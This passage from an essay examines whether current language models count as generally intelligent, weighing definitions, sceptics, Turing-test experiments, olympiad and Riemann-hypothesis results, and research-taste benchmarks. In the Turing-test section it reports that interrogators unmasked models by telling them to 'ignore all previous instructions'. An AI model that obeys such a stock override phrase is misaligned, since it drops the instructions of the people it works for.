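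The commentary gives no number for "sufficient" and relies instead on paradigm cases, clear examples that fix the meaning of a vague word. Humans are a clear case of general intelligence, while a pocket calculator clearly lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. We learn many ordinary words from examples like these. In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one contributor compared "human intelligence" with Wittgenstein's example of "game", a word that people use without trouble although nobody can define it, and concluded that the concept is incoherent. Another replied that many people consider intelligence a cluster concept, meaning roughly that several features count towards it and no single one is decisive. The reply seems better, since "game" is useful even without a definition.

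In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shane Legg gave a reason for using people as the standard. He and Hutter had earlier devised a universal measure of intelligence without a human standard, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, and so on an arbitrary weighting of tasks. Legg came to think that human intelligence in a human environment was the natural choice, because we know what it is, we know that it is possible and we have seen how much it can change the world.

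In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) consider the choice of humans as the standard hard to justify. They say apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and ask why apes aren't the standard. This point about apes is compatible with the commentary's criterion. If people are a clear case of general intelligence, anything that matches them has enough breadth and depth, but something with less may also have enough.

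The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes the more basic complaint that none of this is a proper definition. He argues that the definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as those that require intelligence. He also considers it too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence could meet it, just as pyrite would count as gold if we defined gold as a yellow metal. Finally, he objects that it lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics and science, without stating what intelligence is. Feser himself defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

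The charge of circularity is weak, because the list of domains and the two clear cases give the criterion content that does not depend on the word "cognitive". The pyrite example is more troubling. People could identify samples of gold long before they knew any chemistry, and chemists later showed that some things that looked like the samples were not gold. Paradigm cases can work in the same way for intelligence. Pointing at people doesn't tell us whether another thing must resemble them in what it can do or in how it does it to be intelligent. Chen and colleagues say that what it can do is what counts, but the examples alone do not establish this.

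### What general intelligence does not require

Chen and colleagues then rule out four requirements, the first of which is perfection. We do not expect every physicist to match Einstein's insights, and few people, if any, have perfect command even of their own specialism. A machine that makes mistakes in physics may therefore still have enough depth in the subject.

Universality is the second thing the criterion does not require. No individual can do every cognitive task, and other species can do things that people can't. The commentary gives the example of the octopus, which controls its eight arms independently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or inside a star. They think it would be unfair for a dolphin to blame us for performing poorly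 in its environment, and just as unfair for us to judge a language model by how it copes in a desert without a power source.

Third, a generally intelligent system doesn't have to resemble a human. Chen and colleagues treat intelligence as a functional property that different materials can support. A machine therefore doesn't have to copy the structure of the brain or understand human cultural references, just as we wouldn't demand either of intelligent aliens. Feser accepts that intelligence can look different in other beings but asks how different it can be. Someone who claimed that a stone was intelligent could also say that it need not share our cognitive architecture. The requirement of breadth and depth rules out the stone, which can't do anything in any domain, but it doesn't determine which departures from the human pattern would matter in a system that can do a great deal.

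Daniel Story raised a related problem at Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues accuse people who demand a body of "anthropocentric bias", yet the informal definition is itself based on the tasks that a human can do. Story notes that a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still fail at many of these tasks. Chen and colleagues can reply that the informal definition was only a starting point. But mathematics, language and science are on their list of domains largely because people value them, so humans still influence both which abilities count and how much ability is enough.

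The fourth thing they rule out is superintelligence. No human greatly exceeds humans in almost all cognitive areas, so general intelligence cannot require it.

All four exclusions have a limit. A system that doesn't need every ability may still need particular ones, as a car needs wheels.

### Degrees without a sharp threshold

The commentary says that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Vague words commonly lack exact boundaries. Nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night, but noon is certainly day. Children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, at different levels and with different strengths.

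Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have tried to grade generality explicitly. The fifth and highest level of their scale, which *Defining AI Agents* describes, requires a system that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks in every domain. That standard is close to the composite human, but it makes more sense as the top of a scale than as an entry requirement.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale can measure intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it becomes more general as the goals and environments become more varied. Suppose someone lists every type of task, gives each one a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. An equally plausible set of weights would give a very different number. They conclude that general intelligence is not something a system "either possesses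 or fails to possess".

Chen and colleagues can agree with most of this and still answer yes, because a clear case needs no exact scale. It is harder to say whether LLMs are a clear case. Dusk lies between day and night on a single line, but a system that surpasses people at some things and fails at others that people find easy doesn't lie between a calculator and a person in that way. The contributor who compared intelligence with games imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. We could argue for ever about whether that is a game, because we never needed the word to cover such a thing. *Turing cycles* makes a similar point about "human-level intelligence", which its author regards as a "grab bag" of abilities. On that view, the answer to the commentary's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

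### The argument in steps

The reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual person matches the best human at every task, and none is perfect, universally able or superintelligent.
3. So general intelligence does not require any of these things.
4. It requires enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and people are clear examples of having enough.
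5. The same standard applies to machines, even if they work differently from people.
6. Current LLMs have enough breadth and depth by that standard.
7. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, and step 3 follows from the first two, because a concept can't require a feature that clear examples of it lack. Step 6 is a factual claim, and Chen and colleagues offer evidence for it at three levels of difficulty. Steps 1, 4 and 5 are the philosophical claims.

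Step 4 is a stronger claim than step 3. The first three steps eliminate some proposed requirements, but they can't show that only breadth and depth remain. People share many other traits, such as remembering yesterday, continuing to learn, pursuing their own goals and having bodies. Chen and colleagues need to show that each of these is inessential, and they try to do so with imaginary cases, such as aliens and oracles, and with replies to objections.

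It is not obvious what would make the comparison in step 5 fair. Another contributor to Leiter Reports objected that AI has data, memory and computing power that no human has, and that a human with the same resources would probably do at least as well. The contributor suggested comparing machines with humans that use the same energy and space, and likened the present comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight.

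This does not work as an objection to the machine's ability, because a person with an extraordinary memory is not less intelligent for having it. It is stronger as a warning about evidence, because a good exam result is a weaker sign of reasoning if the candidate may have memorised similar questions.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is mainly social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with isolated individuals leaves out something essential. They are surely right that people achieve most things together. Curie, for example, relied on instruments and publications produced by others. But we also judge individuals to be intelligent, and step 1 depends only on that everyday judgement.

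### Do people have general intelligence?

Chen and colleagues openly assume that humans have general intelligence. They describe the opposite view as coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. It was less remote than they suggest. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the remark and the dispute that followed. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave chess as one example, saying people are far worse at it than computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

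Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He also thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly.

LeCun then developed the case with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. The first is that an average educated person can do a wide range of things. They answer that this person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in any task, whether medicine or plumbing. They answer that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest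 chess player ever, is not good at chess by any objective measure, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. Against Hassabis, they argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because the time and memory people actually have let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't undermine step 1. It shows that people are not universally able, which Chen and colleagues say themselves. They use "general" to mean able in many domains rather than one or a few, and people clearly are.

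Goldfeder and colleagues also object that it is circular to define generality in human terms and then hold up humans as the model of it. They are partly right, because this makes Step 1 true almost by definition. The metal bar that once defined the metre was also a metre long by definition, but it was still useful for measuring other things. They disagree with the commentary mainly over what to measure. They want to judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they do not think language alone is enough for intelligence.

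Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a different sceptic, the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have a set of more specific intellectual capacities and no flexible, all-purpose mechanism. A person with many specific capacities can still have breadth and depth, so Gardner's view would be a serious problem only if the criterion required an all-purpose mechanism.

The commentary also doesn't depend on the "general intelligence" that psychologists measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that research on human testing already defines the term and that the AI debate has mostly ignored this definition. Psychologists use the term for a statistical factor that accounts for why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The factor describes a pattern in many people's scores, so it doesn't establish how much ability one person or machine needs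 to count as generally intelligent.

If the sceptics were right, Chen's conditional claim to Johnson would still be true, but only because nobody would have general intelligence for an LLM to match. The stronger conclusion, that AGI exists, requires step 1 to be true.

Chen and colleagues say that Turing would have shared their assumption. Kenny Easwaran doubted this at Daily Nous. Turing had a precise idea of universality for computation. A universal machine can do whatever any other computing machine can do, given a description of that machine. Easwaran sees no clear sign that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. A universal machine is usually much slower than the machine it imitates, so if intelligence includes responding quickly enough, the universal machine could be much less intelligent.

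Easwaran thinks it is natural to read Turing as saying that intelligence is behaviour that suits a range of circumstances. On that reading, people clearly have a broad kind of intelligence, whatever Turing would have called it. The doubt therefore affects the commentary's claim to Turing's support more than it affects step 1.

### Three people and a machine

An example with invented scores shows how much the criterion depends on what "a human" means. Suppose an engineer, a translator, a shop manager and a machine are tested on five abilities, each scored out of 100.

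| Ability | Engineer | Translator | Shop manager | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 25 | 35 | 85 |
| Writing | 55 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Foreign languages | 10 | 90 | 20 | 95 |
| Planning | 60 | 55 | 90 | 60 |
| Remembering new information | 75 | 70 | 80 | 5 |

Four different rules give these results:

| Rule | Engineer | Translator | Shop manager | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
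| Top experts: equal the best person in every ability | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Composite human: score at least 50 in every ability | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Individual person: score at least 50 in any three abilities | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Common floor: never score below the weakest of the three people | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The first two rules exclude all three people, so by the commentary's argument neither rule can be a test of general intelligence. The third rule is one rough way to turn "sufficient breadth and depth" into numbers. Its exact numbers are arbitrary, as Chen and colleagues would expect. If the pass mark were 55, the shop manager would fail.

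Averaging the scores would not remove the arbitrariness. With equal weights, the machine comes first with 65 points, ahead of the translator with 64. If memory counts double, the machine comes last with 55, behind the shop manager with 59. This illustrates Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about weights.

The fourth rule requires the common floor, the abilities that almost every person has. All three people pass it, so nobody can object that it excludes humans. The machine fails because it remembers almost nothing new. The commentary's argument removes the demand for the best human score in everything, but it does not settle whether a machine may lack an ability that nearly everyone has.

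### The common floor

Legg defended a version of this floor in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), released two months before the commentary. He defined "minimal AGI" as a system that can do at least the mental tasks that people ordinarily manage. Much like Chen and colleagues, he argued that many people would fail a much higher minimum, though we believe that people have some sort of general intelligence. He also rejected a lower one, because a system below his minimum would fail at things we expect of almost anybody. He uses "full AGI" for a later stage that covers the full range of what humans can achieve, including new theories in physics.

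Legg would apply the definition in two stages. The system first takes a large set of tests for which researchers know the typical human performance, and a failure on any of them counts against it. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may even examine the system's inner workings. If they find nothing, Legg would for practical purposes call it AGI.

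Legg thought the systems of December 2025 fell short of this standard, and mentioned continual learning and some kinds of visual reasoning among their weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he thought there was an even chance that minimal AGI would exist by 2028. Legg and the commentary reject the composite for nearly the same reason, but they disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

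If Legg's first stage allowed no failures, it would exclude many people whom we consider intelligent. Suppose that the set has 1,000 tasks, that 99% of people can do each one, and that failures are independent. Only about one person in 23,000 would pass them all. In reality, failures tend to cluster in the same people, so more would pass, but many would still fail. The argument against the composite human therefore also applies to this version of the floor.

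Chilson and Schwitzgebel give another reason to tolerate isolated failures. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. A bizarre mistake on one kind of task wouldn't show that such an AI lacks general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it.

Setting a minimum standard for whole abilities avoids these problems. Forgetting one name would not count against a machine, but being unable to remember anyone's name would. A machine that lacks an ability could pass only if someone could argue that its other strengths compensate or that the ability was never essential.

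When a machine lacks some ability, Chen and colleagues usually argue that the ability was never essential to general intelligence. They look for a real or imaginary being that lacks it and that we would still consider generally intelligent. They use Stephen Hawking to show that general intelligence doesn't require physical movement, and an amnesiac could be used to make the same argument about memory. This is a good way to test one ability at a time. But if a machine lacks several abilities that almost everyone has, it isn't enough to find a different person who lacks each one, because general intelligence might survive the loss of any one of them but not the loss of them all.

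## The evidence offered at three levels, and results since

To show that current LLMs have enough breadth and depth, Chen and colleagues offer what they call a cascade of evidence, in which each level is harder to reach than the last. They compare this with the way we judge people. We become more confident of someone's intelligence as we see them do harder things, and no single test is conclusive.

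In Johnson's summary, the Turing-test level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation; the expert level requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning; and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In the commentary, the superhuman level also requires consistent superiority over leading experts in a range of fields. Chen and colleagues held that the LLMs of early 2026 had reached the first two levels. They don't think AGI requires the third, because people don't reach it.

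A few people, such as Einstein, have made revolutionary discoveries, but nobody has consistently outdone the leading experts in one field after another. Since nearly everyone falls short on both counts, a machine's failure to do these things is weak evidence against general intelligence, although success would be strong evidence for it.

None of the levels requires lasting memory. A critic who thinks general intelligence requires the common floor could therefore accept all the evidence and still deny that LLMs are generally intelligent.

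### Five minutes of conversation

The best-known evidence for the Turing-test level is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). (Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at UC San Diego, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the commentary.) Their test had three players, as Turing's did. An interrogator typed messages on a split screen to two witnesses at once, a person and a program, and after at most five minutes decided which was the person.

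Earlier experiments often used a simpler version with one witness at a time. Jones and Bergen expected the three-player version to be harder for a machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one is human. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and the median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

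The table shows how often interrogators took each program for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
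| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators were not simply guessing, since guessing would also give a model a score of about 50%. Interrogators recognised the human 77% of the time when the alternative was ELIZA. When it was GPT-4.5 with a persona, they did significantly worse than chance, picking the model as the human more often than they picked the actual person.

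The persona was a set of written instructions for the model to behave like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops and apostrophes, and not pretend to know much about the world. The model won by hiding most of what it could do. Without the persona, it was just as capable but won half as often. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, even though only GPT-4o can write essays and computer code.

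The win rate is a poor measure of breadth or depth because the interrogators seldom tested either. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness and only indirectly a test of intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence doesn't require humanlikeness, so by their own criterion GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is weaker evidence of general intelligence than its fame suggests, and its 36% without the persona is hardly evidence against it.

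The experiment shows that a model can hold an adequate conversation with a stranger, as the Turing-test level requires. Turing predicted that interrogators would make the right identification at most 70% of the time. Even when GPT-4.5 played without the persona, interrogators were right in only 64% of games overall, though the undergraduates were right in 72%. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that longer games, expert interrogators or a prize for correct answers might produce different results. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. There is more direct evidence for basic literacy, such as the full marks Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for reading and writing.

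### Mathematics, fiction and laboratory science

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025, experimental LLMs from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The models worked within the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

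The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers, and a proof earns few points unless the whole argument works. Solving them is therefore good evidence of depth in mathematics, but little evidence of depth in other subjects. Even within mathematics, a contest problem is easier than research in one respect, because contestants know that a fairly short solution exists.

A gold medal isn't evidence of generality either. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and its published timeline lists a 2025 gold for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover, both systems specialised in mathematics. As with chess, we can infer a broad ability to learn from a teenager's medal but not from a machine's.

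*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment in creative writing. Doctoral students of English literature chose 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. Expert writers and LLMs then imitated the authors' styles in short passages, and readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them.

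In a related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the model was given only a prompt. Their preference reversed when the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on an author's complete works. Lay readers preferred the AI writing.

The fine-tuned models show that an LLM can reach expert depth in literary imitation. But each needed extra training for this one purpose, and the commentary's claim is about general-purpose models, whose writing the experts rejected. The expert level requires only competent creative work, though, and a prompted model whose writing ordinary readers prefer to that of trained writers probably meets that standard for a short passage. Imitating a known style for a page is much easier than planning a novel or inventing a style.

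In the interviews afterwards, when they learned that they had preferred the AI's passages, many of the writers said that the value of writing lay more in the process and the intention than in the quality of the text. People who accept an LLM's results but deny its intelligence respond in a similar way. In both cases, people may have discovered what mattered all along, or they may be avoiding the result.

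The commentary's evidence about research includes *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes cases in mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science in which GPT-5 contributed new steps to ongoing research. Four of the cases led to new mathematical results, which the human authors checked carefully.

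This is better evidence of breadth than the olympiad, because one model contributed to six sciences at a level that specialists found useful. But the paper is a collection of successes, so we can't learn from it how often GPT-5 misled researchers or how it would have done on a random sample of problems. Half of the paper's 14 authors also worked for OpenAI. People did much of the work, including choosing the problems, keeping the conversation going and deciding which of the model's ideas were right. The cases therefore show that GPT-5 was a useful collaborator in many fields, but not that it was an expert in them.

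Rizvi and colleagues (2025), from Yale and Google, tested an LLM's prediction in the laboratory. They trained the model on the activity of genes in individual cells, written as "sentences" in which the most active genes come first. They used it to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and looked for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this. In tests on human cells, the drug had no effect by itself, but combining it with a low dose of the signal produced about 50% more of the molecular display that immune cells detect.

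The result is impressive because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed. But it is a single confirmed prediction from a model trained specifically for cell biology, and the researchers framed the question, chose the two conditions to compare and did the experiments. As evidence of general intelligence, it is closer to AlphaFold's success with proteins than to GPT-5's varied contributions.

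These results come from different systems, so they shouldn't be added together. GPT-4.5 held the conversations, experimental models solved the olympiad problems, fine-tuned models wrote the passages that experts preferred, GPT-5 helped the scientists, and a cell-biology model proposed the drug. Chen and colleagues reject the composite human as a standard. By the same reasoning, a composite of several systems can't meet the standard for an individual.

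The commentary can largely avoid this problem by relying on GPT-5 alone. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 high scores for knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning. Together with the research cases, these scores are stronger evidence of breadth and depth in one system than the Turing test or the drug discovery. The evidence is good for academic subjects but weaker for practical reasoning, which none of these studies examined directly.

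### The Riemann hypothesis

By December 2026, AI had produced results that make the superhuman level worth considering too. These results came from later models, so they don't show what the LLMs of February 2026 could do.

The most famous concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given number. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. The hypothesis implies that the error in the estimate always stays within tight bounds. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

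AI progress on the Riemann hypothesis was fast. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a staff member asking Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but an unreleased version improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeros obey the hypothesis. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, which human experts had managed to work through. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

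The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that both the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, endorsed the proof the next day. The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, but it came without a readable explanation. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) recounts that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

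The AI must have written nearly all of the code, since a person writing 1,000 lines a day would need over 46 years. But by his own account, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom Romero quotes, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The proof also depends on theories people had built over decades. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that it seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a far-reaching set of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics. Claude therefore did not create the subject from scratch, though this doesn't lessen the achievement, since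 a human proof would also have drawn on earlier theories.

The proof was clearly revolutionary in the sense that it settled a question of the greatest importance that had defeated everyone else. By the end of November, it had not changed how people understood the subject, as Einstein's theory of relativity had done in physics, because nobody could yet explain why the proof worked. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the real object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Most mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so any revolution in understanding will have to come from the proof's methods. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, thought the result could rank among the highest achievements in mathematics once people understood it properly.

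Radziwiłł's complaint is fair as a judgment of the state of mathematics, but weaker as a judgment of the ability of whoever found the proof. Someone who proved the Riemann hypothesis and explained it terribly would still have shown extraordinary mathematical ability. It is harder to decide whose ability this proof shows, because the evidence is about Alpöge and Claude together.

### The equations of fluids

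Other results from the same autumn combined human and machine work differently. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow that obeys these equations can ever break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. Mathematicians call this a blow-up.

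On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described it as the second Millennium problem to be solved, and reported rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all allegations. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, wrote that the announcement set off a debate about how to divide the credit between people and machines. They quote Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, as calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the match in which a computer beat the world chess champion.

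Alpöge and Buckmaster had just released a related proof, with significant AI input. They showed that solutions to several fluid equations, including the Euler equations for a fluid without friction, can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They had worked out how to build a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples, so that the existing flow amplifies each new set until it takes over. Their version needed a force that was not completely smooth, and Alpöge and Buckmaster removed that limitation.

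According to Quanta Magazine, human work on the question goes back to at least 2013, when Hou and Luo used computer simulations to look for a situation in which a fluid inside a cylinder might blow up.

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations, proved that blow-up can happen even without an outside force. Tao judged the Euler proof human-readable. The Navier–Stokes paper still needed rewriting, but its general strategy was clear. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a computer construct an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved an exact solution lies close to it. Tao described this as one of the approaches mathematicians had expected to work. People had thus supplied much of the plan, and the AI's main contribution was probably carrying out a very difficult calculation and proof.

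That is a major achievement, but it lacks the conceptual originality people usually expect of a revolutionary discovery. On a strict reading, AI had not clearly met that part of the superhuman level by December 2026. If solving the greatest open problems in a field is enough, AI and people working together had met it in mathematics.

### Comparisons with leading experts

A model can produce one extraordinary proof and still fail at many other problems, and results in mathematics may not hold in other fields. To find out whether models are consistently better than leading experts, researchers have to compare the two on many tasks. The most useful comparisons come from AI research.

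METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take, recorded over a large set of tasks, most of them in software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who took part.

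A 27-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for that long or can replace the person for three days. The measure shows impressive depth in one kind of work, but a 50% success rate is not consistent performance, and the people in the comparison were skilled professionals, not necessarily leaders in their field.

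METR also tried tasks that require judgement, and the results were much worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article plausibly attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Developers can use it most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

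Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a stronger result in *TasteVal*, which tests how well models choose experiments, a task that involves some judgement. Each of its eight open-ended AI research problems has a fixed goal. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is always the same, so a model can't win by being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

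The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They scored efficiency by how much computing a model needed to match that attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43% of the computing to get equally far, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. From December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled roughly every three months.

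This comes closer than METR's measure to showing superiority over experts, and people did little during the runs. But the margin is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The models were also compared with the best of about three recruited experts per problem, on average, who may not be among the best in the world. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured final scores instead of efficiency, the leading models' performance doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The researchers also chose the problems, and choosing a problem is a large part of what makes a leading scientist.

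Models did worse in studies of that choice. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals and selected 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what scientists in four areas published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were far worse at predicting the specific approaches.

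Both studies measure agreement with human researchers, so neither can show that a model's judgement is better than theirs. A model would lose points in *IdeaTaste* for a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of in 2026, just as machines could be identified in the Turing test because they knew too much. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against the models than they seem. METR's finding is stronger evidence because its researchers judged the models' proposed tests directly and could approve of an unexpected idea.

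## Objections about what the systems are said to lack

Some critics accept that LLMs can solve olympiad problems and help to prove theorems, but deny that this makes them intelligent, because they think the systems lack something intelligence needs. Chen and colleagues answer ten objections to their conclusion, and six are of this kind. The six are that LLMs only recombine their training data, have no model of the world, understand only words, and lack a body, agency and a sense of self.

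Such an objection can be answered by arguing either that LLMs have what they are said to lack or that a being could be generally intelligent without it. Chen and colleagues mostly make the first argument about recombination, world models and words, where experiments can help decide who is right. They make the second argument about bodies and agency.

### Recombining the training data

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to occur together and not on what they mean. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They argued that readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text written by someone who meant it. Johnson reports a version with an added prediction, that LLMs must fail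 on truly new problems because they merely recombine patterns without genuine understanding. This version is stronger because experiments can test it.

Turing discussed an older version of the parrot objection. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. Lovelace was right about a machine that needs instructions for every step. Nobody could order such a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows the steps. LLMs are not given instructions for every step, so her argument does not apply directly to them. The parrot objection adapts it by putting the people who wrote the training data in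 the programmer's place.

The commentary cites two studies in reply. The more convincing is by Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a state that nobody can observe directly. The state changes from time to time, and it affects what people do observe. Imagine a lamp that flashes red 90% of the time in state A and 10% of the time in state B, and otherwise flashes green. Between flashes there is a 10% chance that it switches state. Someone who knows these numbers, but not the state, can calculate the chance that the next flash will be red:

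| Flashes so far | Chance that the next is red |
|---|---|
| Green | 24% |
| Red, green | 40% |
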